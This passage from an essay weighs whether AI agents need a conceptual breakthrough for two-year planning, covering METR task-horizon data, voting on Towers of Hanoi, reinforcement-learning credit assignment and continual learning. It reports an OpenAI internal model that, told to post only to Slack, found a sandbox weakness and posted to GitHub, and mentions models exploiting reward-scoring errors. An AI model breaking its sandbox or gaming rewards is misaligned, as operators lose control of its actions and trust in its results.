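The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to measurements by METR, a research organisation that rates tasks by how long a skilled person needs for them and records how often AI agents complete them. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute that the person would need, so its success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task. If it completes tasks of length *h* half the time, it completes a task of length *t* with probability (1/2)^(*t*/*h*), and doubling the length squares the probability.

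Under this model, the task length for 80 per cent success should be about a third of the length for 50 per cent, because setting (1/2)^(*t*/*h*) equal to 0.8 gives *t*/*h* = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, METR estimated 15 minutes for 80 per cent success and 59 minutes for 50 per cent, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given how noisy the estimates were.

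Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from failures. People seemed to do better on long tasks. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6 per cent success at twelve hours, but their measured success was above 20 per cent. Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier failures, though pooling people of different ability could produce the same curve.

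Later data fit the constant rate less well. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) fitted curves to METR's newer release, and the ratio was a quarter or less for nine of the ten strongest models. One ratio of 0.25 could be noise, but nine ratios that low are harder to dismiss, even though the models attempted many of the same tasks. Ord had by then changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a curve that lets the risk per minute change during a task. Hamilton found that the risk fell for every model, and fell faster for people. If so, agents would do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks beyond their 50 per cent length, and worse on shorter ones. Ord also warned that nobody knows how long a task agents can complete 99 per cent of the time, because two curves that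 fit the data about equally well give answers that differ by a factor of twenty.

Zhao objects that the success rate can flatten out over longer tasks even if the risk of failure doesn't fall within any task. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of ten minutes and the other half a half-life of ten hours. Overall success falls to 47 per cent at one hour but only to 44 per cent at two, because almost all the harder tasks have already failed by the first hour. The risk appears to have nearly vanished, though it is constant within each task. Ord himself raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

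To get round the problem, Zhao compares repeated attempts at the same task. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, even if some tasks are riskier per minute than others. The task length at which an agent has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding twice in a row should therefore be half the length at which it has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding once. For the typical model in the newer data, however, it is shorter by a factor of only about 1.6. One long task is therefore harder than two tasks of half the length, which is what we would expect if long tasks required something that short ones do not.

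That would be evidence for Shah's conjecture about long-term planning, but it is fragile. When Zhao keeps only the tasks in the newer release whose lengths were measured by timing people, the 95 per cent intervals for all ten strongest models include a constant risk or lie above it. The older release gives firmer results for its five strongest models, but they rest on assumptions that Zhao says cannot be verified from the data. A task that takes a person two hours may also be a harder kind of task than one that takes an hour. To separate this from a risk that rises during the work, researchers would have to stop the same task at several lengths and count the failures at each.

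### When the plan is supplied

Sinha and colleagues gave language models the plan and the knowledge for a task, so the models only had to carry out the steps. The knowledge was a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. The plan was the word supplied on each turn, and the model looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Seven freely available models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, were tested and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first step right nearly every time. But the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake in more than half its runs within fifteen turns. With a steady accuracy of 99 per cent per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fail in half its runs. Larger models lasted longer, although the task needed no more knowledge than the smaller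 ones had.

The models' accuracy fell as the task went on, whereas the simple formula holds it constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. With a fully correct record, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, so at that size the length of the record alone had little effect. But the more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and making the models larger didn't fix this. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

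Reasoning before each answer kept earlier errors from making later ones more likely. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason first were as accurate on turn 100 when all the previous answers in their record were wrong as when they were all correct. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120 steps in a turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and GPT-5 completed 2,176.

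Keeping a running total is a very artificial task, and the researchers say that success at it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also reviewed annotated failures from three more realistic tests of agents and judged that between 20 and 48 per cent of the failures resembled the same pattern of mistakes leading to more mistakes, though such judgements are subjective. The main result is secure enough without those judgements. A model can have a complete plan, understand every step and still fail because the task is long, so failure at a long task does not by itself show that a system cannot plan.

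Deleting all but the last few turns from the record also helped, because the next total depends only on the current total. The executor in the meadow loop already works without the record, but the plan maker has to read it, including the failures. The plan maker therefore can't use this remedy in the same way.

### A million moves by vote

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to an extremely long task, the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks has 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate soon dropped to zero with more.

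The researchers used a separate call to a model for every move. Each call received a rule, the previous move and the position of the disks, and returned one move and the new position. The rule was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Its error rate on single moves was on the order of one in a thousand, which would still mean about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle.

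They therefore put each move to a vote, sampling answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. To work out how reliable this is, suppose that each vote is right with probability *p*, independently of the rest, and that all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins after *w* wrong votes and *w* + *k* right ones. Its probability is *p*^(*w*+*k*) × (1 − *p*)^*w*. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*^*w* × (1 − *p*)^(*w*+*k*). The first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the second, whatever *w* is. Every winning sequence has a mirror image of this kind, so the odds in favour of the right answer are *p*^*k* to (1 − *p*)^*k*, and it wins with probability

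*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

With *p* = 0.99, a single vote has odds of 99 to 1 of being right. A lead of three votes raises the odds to 99³, or 970,299 to 1. Over 1,048,575 moves, we should still expect 1.08 wrong decisions, with about a 34 per cent chance of none. A lead of four raises the odds to about 96 million to 1 and the chance of no wrong decisions to 98.9 per cent, while adding about one call per move. Each further vote in the lead allows a task about 99 times as long at the same reliability.

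Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes, which was enough because their model's error rate was well below 1 per cent, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. They also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (pieces of words), since such answers were often signs of a confused model. Discarding them mattered because the formula requires mistakes to be independent. In a trial that ran 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, no move went wrong both times. In the full run, however, a few moves were strangely difficult, and one took 18 rounds of voting for no reason the researchers could see.

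Voting had helped little when Sinha and colleagues tried it on the running total. One likely reason is that all their samples on each turn followed the same record, including its mistakes, so they tended to be wrong at the same time. In the Hanoi system, by contrast, every call started from a clean description of the puzzle.

The Hanoi result partly supports Dai's side of the argument. Calls that each made one move added up to a run of over a million steps, with no special training and only ordinary software connecting them.

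But no call had to think further ahead than its own move. The rule contains everything that connects the first move with the last, and the researchers put it in the prompt. They distinguish "insights", such as plans and strategies, from execution, and say clearly that they set out to test execution. They also report that models asked for a strategy most often suggest this same one. However, it is a standard solution to a famous puzzle, and most two-year projects have no such rule.

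The voting also depends on the puzzle, because two answers to "which disk moves next?" are either identical or different, so a program can count them. If ten calls each wrote a plan for the meadow, the council would have ten different plans with one vote each. The researchers calculate that the method's cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, because two answers must agree on every move. Nothing unexpected happens in the puzzle either, so a plan carried out without errors always works.

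### When nobody has divided the task

In an appendix, Meyerson and colleagues took a first step beyond supplied rules. They asked GPT-4.1 mini to split multiplication problems into two simpler problems, say how to combine the answers, and then split the simpler problems again. Other calls voted on the proposed splits and on the results. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and 95 per cent of products of six-digit numbers. This is an advance on the puzzle because the model found the splits itself, but schoolbooks already explain how to break a multiplication into smaller ones.

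*LEAD* (2026) tests voting on single moves in Checkers Jumping, another puzzle that models can attempt one move at a time. On certain hard moves, the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, and more votes do not help because voting corrects random mistakes but reinforces consistent ones. By the formula, if a model is right 20 per cent of the time and its mistakes agree, a vote with a lead of three is right only 1.5 per cent of the time. *LEAD* proposes having the model look beyond the next move and pooling the evidence from several steps. This method solved larger puzzles than voting did, so looking even a few moves ahead can provide some of what a single step lacks.

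Dividing a task can also fail because the solver can't do the parts. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) studies systems that must find a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. One model proposes an intermediate result, and a separate solver looks for the operation that produces it. In one example, a model trained without regard to the solver proposes an intermediate result that no single operation can produce. In another, the solver fails even when the parts are taken from the correct program. The remedy is to reward the first model for proposing parts that the solver can handle. This suggests that a good plan has to fit what the executor can do, which a planner built separately may not account for.

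In other designs, a model divides the job as part of normal operation. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a manager model breaks a job into parts, hands them to other agents and revises the division as those agents finish, much like the loop in the meadow project. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes a planner model trained on how well its divisions work when other models carry them out.

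*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) has the largest hand-labelled collection of agent runs discussed here. People read 2,620 runs of between 20 and 200 steps, by agents built on Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and other models, and marked the first mistake in each. The first mistakes that most often led to failure were errors of reasoning and planning, which suggests that execution is not the main weakness of current agents. "Planning" here means choosing what to do over the next few dozen actions, which is far short of planning over two years. Still, this result is the opposite of what Sinha and colleagues found with their running total, and the agents in these runs had to make their own plans.

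An agent may recover from a bad decision if it notices the mistake, but the evidence that models can do this is discouraging. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the steps of an agent's run. On the longest quarter of runs, their accuracy in finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points, though one version of Gemini held up fairly well when it reasoned first. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 27 per cent of its own errors and a much more accurate model corrected only 17 per cent. The more accurate model still ended up with far fewer errors, and those it made were presumably harder to spot. But the comparison does suggest that models won't automatically get better at correcting their mistakes as they become more accurate.

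A bad plan can still be an accident, in which case running the agent again would often produce a good one. METR's data allow a rough check, because agents attempted many of the tasks several times. Zhao cites an analysis by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, who found that in 83 per cent of cases a model either succeeded on every attempt at a task or failed on every attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 per cent. Much of the failure therefore comes from particular tasks that a given model cannot do, and fewer slips or more votes would not be enough to fix it. A newer model may manage those tasks after more training of the usual kind, so they do not necessarily require a new idea.

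## Whether long-term planning needs a new method of training or design

More training can fix a model's weak spots only if the training exposes them. There is reason to doubt that it can when a plan takes two years to succeed or fail, and this doubt is the strongest argument for Shah's conjecture about a missing idea. Developers improve their models largely by rewarding results, and the longer a decision takes to produce a result, the less the reward reveals about the decision. If this problem becomes severe enough as projects get longer, known methods will never produce a good planner for long projects at an affordable price.

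### One reward at the end of a long task

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions led to the score.

A common but crude solution is to reward or penalize every step of an answer alike, without identifying which step made the difference. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 (2025) by having it answer the same question several times and comparing each answer's score with the group's average. Every token in an answer became a little more likely if the answer beat the average, and a little less likely if it fell short.

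Suppose a developer trained the plan maker for the council's meadow this way, on eight simulated attempts, three of which ended with twenty kinds of flower. In one of those three, the plan maker chose the right month for the yellow rattle but wasted £300 on fertiliser, which mostly helps the grass. The training reinforces both decisions equally. It discourages buying fertiliser only over many attempts, because fertiliser turns up more often among the failures.

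We can estimate how many attempts that takes. Suppose an attempt contains *n* decisions, each equally likely to be good or bad, and the score is the number of good decisions minus the number of bad ones. Changing one decision from bad to good raises the score by 2. The other *n* − 1 decisions make the score vary randomly, with a standard deviation of √(*n* − 1). If we sort *m* attempts into two equal halves by whether that one decision was good, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of 2√((*n* − 1)/*m*). This error is larger than the effect until *m* reaches *n* − 1. The number of attempts therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of decisions. Each attempt also gets longer, so the computing power grows with the square of the task's length, and a task a hundred times as long needs ten thousand times as much.

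Real tasks are often easier than this, because a few decisions matter far more than the rest and can be identified sooner. But a pass-or-fail result gives less information than a count of good decisions.

Toby Ord describes the same problem in terms of information in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pre-training, a model learns to predict each next token of existing text, and Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of that training. A pass or fail at the end of a task provides at most 1 bit, and it provides that much only if the model had an even chance of passing. If the model passes 99 per cent of the time, the result provides about 0.08 bits, because it is easy to predict.

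Ord guesses that a model writes about a million tokens in attempting a task that takes a person an hour and a half. If the number of tokens rises in proportion to the person's time, his figures give the following comparison:

| Time a person needs | Tokens per attempt | Most the result can reveal, per million tokens | Pre-training reveals more by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 11,000 | 90 bits | 33,000 |
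| An hour and a half | 1 million | 1 bit | 3 million |
| One day (eight hours) | 5.3 million | 0.19 bits | 16 million |

For the same computing power, then, a developer gets 480 times as many results from one-minute tasks as from one-day tasks.

Ord notes that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn less than the limit from either kind of training. He adds that a score for partial success can carry more than one bit, and that some bits are worth more than others, since whether the work succeeded matters more than the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. This last point probably weakens the comparison considerably. A model that has read most of what people have written about wildflowers can learn botany from that reading, and needs only enough feedback from reinforcement learning to use what it knows.

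The meadow has another difficulty, which more computing power cannot reduce. All the project's calls add up to only fifteen hours of running time, but the flowers still take two years to come up. A developer could plant a thousand meadows at once, but the results would all arrive two years later, and the improved plan maker's next attempt would finish in year four. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who makes the same point about month-long projects, saying that a model that gets a single bit from each one will improve very slowly.

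So the obvious method gets expensive quickly, which is why Ajeya Cotra's forecasting model has a parameter for the length of the task. Developers would need a new idea only if they had no cheaper way to train a planner.

### Practising on short tasks

One way that needs fewer resources is to train a model on short tasks and rely on the ability to carry over to long ones. People learn to run long projects partly this way, and they don't need to finish a hundred two-year projects before an employer trusts them with one.

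In *h1* (2025), Sumeet Motwani and colleagues joined primary-school arithmetic problems into chains, in which each answer feeds into the next problem, and rewarded a model only for the final answer. They lengthened the chains as the model improved. After training, the model was also up to about twice as accurate on harder mathematics problems of a kind it had not practised.

Training a model on short chains of steps before long ones makes a large difference. If a model gets each step right half the time, it completes a twenty-step chain about once in a million attempts, so training on such chains from the start gives it almost no successes to reinforce. If it first practises on short chains until it gets 97 per cent of steps right, it completes the long chain just over half the time, and a pass or fail result is most informative when both are about equally likely.

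This is encouraging, but a chain of sums is long only in its number of steps. It has no early step that looks right at the time and turns out much later to be wrong. A planner needs to know that sowing the wrong seed in October will matter in the July after next, and it's not obvious that practice at shorter projects teaches that.

Ord also doubts that reinforcement learning generalises well. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, once hoped that training a system on one Atari game would make it better at the others, but found that learning one usually got in the way of learning the next. It also had a system that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses. Ord thinks that language models owe their breadth to pre-training, and that their recent gains are largest in mathematics and programming because the laboratories chose those subjects for reinforcement learning. If he is right,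 a model could become very good at day-long programming jobs without getting much better at running a parish project. But language models start with a great deal of knowledge that the game-playing systems lacked, so the comparison may be too pessimistic.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering their instructions during long runs, so their ability to follow instructions on short tasks did not carry over completely. After OpenAI trained the model specifically to remember its instructions, the model followed them for longer.

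### Rewarding the steps

A developer can also score the steps of the work instead of waiting for the result. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought proposed building systems out of steps that people can understand, and judging those steps directly. One advantage, they argued, is that this works where results come too late to train on, as in long-range forecasting and policy.

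It also makes credit assignment easier. If a judge marks each of the sixty steps in the meadow project, an attempt yields up to 60 bits of feedback instead of one, and each mark applies to a specific decision. The judge can also give these marks before the meadow flowers.

Later experiments in mathematics gave mixed results. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) found that on school word problems, rewarding only the final answer produced about as many correct answers as rewarding the steps, but more mistakes in the reasoning. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), collected about 800,000 human judgements of single steps in harder problems and trained a model to imitate them. When they used it to choose among many candidate solutions, it picked a correct one for 78 per cent of problems, compared with 72 per cent for a model trained only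 on final answers. Two years later, DeepSeek tried step-by-step rewards for R1 but gave them up because it was hard to define a step and to judge whether one was right, and the model tended to exploit errors in the scoring.

The weakness of this method for long-term planning is that the judge has to know which steps are good. An ecologist can see in a minute that the council shouldn't sow yellow rattle in April, because other people have already waited years to find out what happens. The model learns from that experience through the judge. This should work wherever people know how to plan, but the judge can't teach the model foresight that nobody has.

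That limit matters less than it might seem to, because Dai's composed agent only needs a plan maker that plans about as well as a competent project manager. Much of what such managers know is in books or can be learned by asking them. Step-by-step judgement offers a way to train that plan maker without running a single two-year episode, but it would not, by itself, produce the superhuman strategist many people imagine when they worry about AGI agents.

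### Training on long episodes

In 2019, the only concrete route to a long-term planner that Shah found somewhat plausible was powerful reinforcement learning in a very complex environment. OpenAI (2018) had already tried something close to this by training five neural networks to play Dota 2, a team strategy game. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each network chooses around 20,000 moves, whereas a game of chess usually takes fewer than 40. The company wrote that researchers, itself included, had generally believed that such long horizons would require "fundamentally new advances", which was much the same intuition as Shah's. Its example of such an advance was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a system learns separately to set subgoals and to reach them.

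Long-term planning did not need a new training method, at least for Dota. OpenAI used an existing algorithm at a far larger scale, with the networks playing against copies of themselves, and the system beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with large scale deep reinforcement learning* (2019) reports that the project relied on existing techniques and ten months of training. OpenAI wrote afterward that it had expected to need sophisticated new algorithms, but that the fundamental improvement it needed was scale.

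The networks had help with credit assignment, though. Besides winning, the training rewarded things that human players watch during a game, such as wealth and kills. It also discounted later rewards, multiplying a reward's weight by 0.9997 for each move of delay. At 7.5 moves a second, the weight halved about every five minutes, so at the start of a 45-minute game the final result counted for only about 0.2 per cent of its full value. Much of the long-term planning must have come from intermediate rewards for things that helped to win the game. OpenAI's engineers also wrote the rules for which items to buy.

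OpenAI tested how much the intermediate rewards mattered in a simpler, one-on-one version of the game. When it rewarded the network only for winning or losing, training was about ten times slower and levelled off for a while partway through. The network still became as good as semi-professional players, though not as good as OpenAI's best version.

It was affordable because Dota runs on a computer. The networks played the equivalent of 180 years of Dota every day, or about two million games. The same 180 years would hold only ninety two-year projects, and nobody has a simulator that can model parish councillors changing their minds or grass coming up on the north half. Shah's scenario worked where the environment was complex but also fast, inexpensive to run and faithful to what it represented.

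Developers have since trained language models on longer episodes of computer work, where programs can be run and tested quickly. In November 2025, OpenAI announced that it had trained a coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to summarize its record of the work when space ran short and continue from the summary. It said the model had worked on single tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests. Moonshot AI's report on its model Kimi K2.5 (2026) directly addresses credit assignment. Moonshot trained a coordinating model to divide a job among helper models, but kept the helpers fixed. If both had been learning at once, a good result might have come from a good division of the work or from a good helper, and Moonshot could not have told which from the reward. Moonshot also gave extra rewards for starting helpers and finishing subtasks, and phased out these rewards during training. The coordinator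 and helpers resemble Shah's plan maker and plan executor, with only the plan maker being trained.

These techniques are useful but hardly conceptual breakthroughs, because summaries, fixed components and temporary rewards were all familiar before anyone applied them to long runs of language models.

An internal model that OpenAI described in July 2026 often kept trying at obstacles where earlier models gave up. In about May, the company had announced that this model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but under the rules of a public benchmark, results were to be posted on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox that confined it, found one and posted the results on GitHub. This is the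 kind of persistence Soares described, though the developers didn't want it here.

OpenAI says it trained this model for long-running tasks but doesn't say how. It mentions no new principle, though a company that had found one might well keep it secret. The account also describes actions that unfold over hours, days or even weeks, which is far less than two years. Mathematics is a favourable case too, because a proof can be checked as soon as it is finished, without waiting for results in the world.

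Lengthening the episodes further just by adding computing power looks hopeless. A task that takes two working years is about 460 times as long as one that takes a working day, so by the square rule above it needs roughly 200,000 times the computing power, even if real-world events could be sped up. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* gives a different reason for pessimism, based on OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models. A developer can get the same improvement by letting a model think 100 times longer or by spending about 10,000 times more on reinforcement learning. The large gains so far were possible because spending on this kind of training started very low. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind this comparison are limited, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

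A long-term planner will probably come from a mixture of learning from text about people's long projects, expert judgement of individual steps, and reinforcement learning on tasks lasting up to days or weeks. None of these methods requires a new idea, but it is uncertain whether together they are enough for planning over two years.

### World models and levels of planning

Some researchers think the problem is in the model's design and that no amount of training will fix it. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, proposed an alternative design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Its central component is a world model, a network that takes the current state and a proposed action and predicts the next state. To plan, the system uses the world model to predict the outcomes of different sequences of actions, then picks the sequence with the best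 predicted outcome.

For long plans, it would do this at several levels. At the top, it might predict that sowing yellow rattle this autumn will leave thinner grass by next summer, without predicting any particular plant. Thin grass then becomes the goal for a lower level, which plans whom to hire and when. Each level plans only a few of its own steps ahead, so the number of combinations stays manageable. If each step offers ten choices, a plan of thirty steps has 10³⁰ possible versions. Splitting it into five stages of six steps, planned separately, leaves five million versions to consider, plus 100,000 ways of arranging the stages. This reduction depends on the stages being fairly independent, and on the system being able to identify which stages to use. How a machine could learn suitable levels for itself was one of the main open problems in LeCun's paper.

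Meta has since built parts of the design. Its V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned to predict what happens next from more than a million hours of video. After training on about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, it could plan the movements to pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. But for those tasks, people gave it pictures of the intermediate goals, and it lacked the higher level that would choose them.

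LeCun has not changed his mind about language models. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, quotes him as saying shortly before he left Meta, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that after some years of scaling it is "back to the age of research again". Their opinions deserve some weight because both men helped create the present methods, but in these remarks neither identifies a task that a language model with tools will fail to do.

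Language models already plan at several levels in words. A coding agent writes a list of stages, expands one into actions and returns to the list. LeCun could fairly reply that words leave out most of the information a robot needs to handle cups and doors, which may be why robots lag behind. But the council's project consists mostly of letters, dates and money, so a model that can't handle physical objects may still manage it. If a world model is the missing breakthrough, nursing and cleaning services need it most, so a complete set of services can't be built without it either.

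The evidence that language models cannot plan at all used to be stronger. Planning researchers test systems on formal problems, which list the possible actions, when each is allowed and what it changes. In Blocksworld, the simplest well-known example, a planner rearranges stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 produced a correct plan only about 12 per cent of the time on average across such problems. Models did much worse when the researchers replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words but kept the logic the same, which suggested that the models were recalling familiar plans instead of working them out.

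Models trained to reason have done better. In 2024, the same group found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 98 per cent of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 53 per cent of those with disguised names. It solved only 24 per cent of larger problems, which needed at least twenty steps. In November 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested newer models on harder problems from an international planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a well-established conventional planning program. Disguising the names still made all the language models perform worse, but by less than in earlier studies.

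So a failure that looked fundamental in 2023 had largely disappeared within about two and a half years, and the main change was reinforcement learning on reasoning. Developers found this method while improving mathematics and programming services, and did not need to set out to build an agent. That holds even if, as a sceptic could argue, the method was itself the conceptual breakthrough.

LAMA, which dates from 2008 and needs no training, could already solve problems of this kind. A composed agent can call it, provided that someone first writes the problem down in formal terms. For the meadow, that would mean listing everything the grass, the weather and the councillors might do. The formal tests measure how well a system finds a plan once the rules of the world are known, but in most long projects working out those rules is the hard part.

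### How far ahead it pays to look

Perhaps no planner can benefit much from looking very far ahead. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that the world is too chaotic for elaborate long-term strategies to work well. More skill and data let a planner predict further ahead, but only up to a point, beyond which even a very sophisticated planner does no better than someone following simple rules of thumb.

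The mathematics of chaos supports them. Suppose an error in our measurement of a market doubles every month. If we measure today's market twice as accurately, we can predict it one month further ahead. To gain ten months, we have to measure it about a thousand times as accurately. By contrast, when small errors add up over the steps of a task, cutting the error rate of each step to a tenth allows a task ten times as long. Better models have therefore been able to extend the length of the tasks they complete much faster than they could extend how far ahead they predict.

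Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and one made up entirely of AI. An AI adviser can recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and people can follow the reasoning and check the result. An AI chief executive would offer something different only if its strategy were too intricate to explain, like a chess computer's decision to sacrifice its queen based on millions of possible continuations. They see little evidence that such strategies work outside games, and doubt that a sensible board would trust one.

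They also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, while doctors scored 1.2 above it. If long-term decisions mainly required reasoning power, one might expect the chief executives to score higher than the doctors. But heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 above the average, so larger companies do seem to have cleverer people at the top. Companies also choose their leaders for experience, connections and the ability to get on with people, none of which the army tested. And the range among human executives is narrow, so these scores are weak evidence about what a much better planner could do.

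A better reply to the argument from chaos is that a good plan seldom depends on detailed prediction. The yellow rattle needs January to be colder than July, and a planner can rely on that without knowing whether it will rain on the pitch on a given day next October. A planner can use the regularities that hold despite the chaos, keep some money in reserve and reconsider the plan when something unexpected happens. Being good at this is a real advantage over two years, even if it involves no intricate strategy.

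Barak and Edelman ask whether AI would be better than people at long-term strategy, and they assume for the sake of argument that someone could build a long-term planner. Their argument suggests that building one may not need a breakthrough. If the best possible two-year plan is only slightly better than a sensible one with regular revisions, then a system that writes sensible plans is nearly as good as a planner can be. Revising the plan well is harder, and it requires the system to learn from what has happened so far.

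### Learning on the job

A person who runs a project for two years is better at it by the end, but a language model's weights stay the same unless its developer retrains it. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines the missing ability as a system's capacity to keep improving throughout its existence. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares today's models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes tattooed on his body.

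The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this is the main obstacle between current models and AGI, though he expects AGI within a decade or two. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he says he thinks firms make limited use of models because the models lack abilities that most jobs require, and he rejects the common explanation that firms are just slow to adopt new technology. He borrows an argument from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, that skilled immigrants fit into an economy straight away and AGI could do the same.

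Byrnes himself makes a stronger claim in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. When someone studies a subject for months, the connections in their brain keep changing. Byrnes thinks that a model with fixed weights can't, in practice, reproduce the result of all those changes just by reading the text in its context window.

In the discussion under the post, Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text without any trace of linear algebra, then given the textbooks to read. He predicts that it could not answer tricky questions that go beyond them. To produce each token, a model passes everything it has read through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones before it. But eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices. If the new concepts build on one another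 in more steps than the layers can handle, the model never reaches the most advanced ones. Byrnes thinks writing notes doesn't help, because to a model that hasn't understood the subject, the notes are just more textbook material.

Byrnes's main critic in the discussion agreed that current models would fail the test, but not that they must. When a model writes a sentence, the output of its last layer is fed back into its first. If the model puts a new concept into a form that its early layers can process quickly, it can later use that concept as a building block. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write such explanations for itself, and to detect when one isn't working and try another. The critic admitted that this might be messy and very inefficient. Another participant found Byrnes's argument about layers convincing. Byrnes himself says that nobody has done the experiment, so for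 now the dispute is about whose picture of a model's inner workings is more accurate.

For most long projects it may not matter who is right. Over two years, the council's plan maker has to learn that rattle fails on the north half, that one contractor is unreliable and that the treasurer likes to see receipts. These are new facts in familiar terms, and a model can use them by reading a page of notes. The critic made a similar point about AI research, where he thought the existing concepts were good enough for a great deal of further progress. Byrnes's argument applies fully to a project meant to found a new field, and there it may well be correct.

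The notes themselves could be much better. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to write them, by rewarding a model when its notes help on later tasks and penalising it when they get too long. The author had not tested the idea. The training would use ordinary reinforcement learning, but with longer episodes, because a note written today may not help until months later. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares such aids to the fixed wings of an aeroplane, which flies without flapping them. But it also gives reasons to doubt that they will be enough, including the difficulty of finding the right note among many.

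A model's weights can also be changed while it works. One commenter on Byrnes's post pointed to a method that the company Sakana published in February 2026, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small adjustment to the model's weights. Byrnes thought this clever but did not count it as real continual learning. An old problem with repeated retraining is that networks tend to lose earlier abilities as they gain new ones.

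Even if Patel is right that continual learning needs a new idea, services would need that idea as much as AGI would. Patel argues that models can't do most ordinary jobs because they never learn how a particular office works, and a bookkeeping or nursing service has that problem as much as an agent does. Continual learning would therefore be one of the *n* breakthroughs that a complete set of services requires, not the extra one for AGI.

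A defender of Drexler could answer that a service's developers can collect experience from many short jobs, retrain the model and release a better version, whereas an agent has to learn in the middle of its only project. But the meadow loop can benefit from retraining too, because it can call any plan maker. If a better one comes out in month nine, the council can switch to it that afternoon and give it the same record. The new model will lack any knowledge of this particular field that isn't in the record, and how much that matters probably varies a lot from one project to another.

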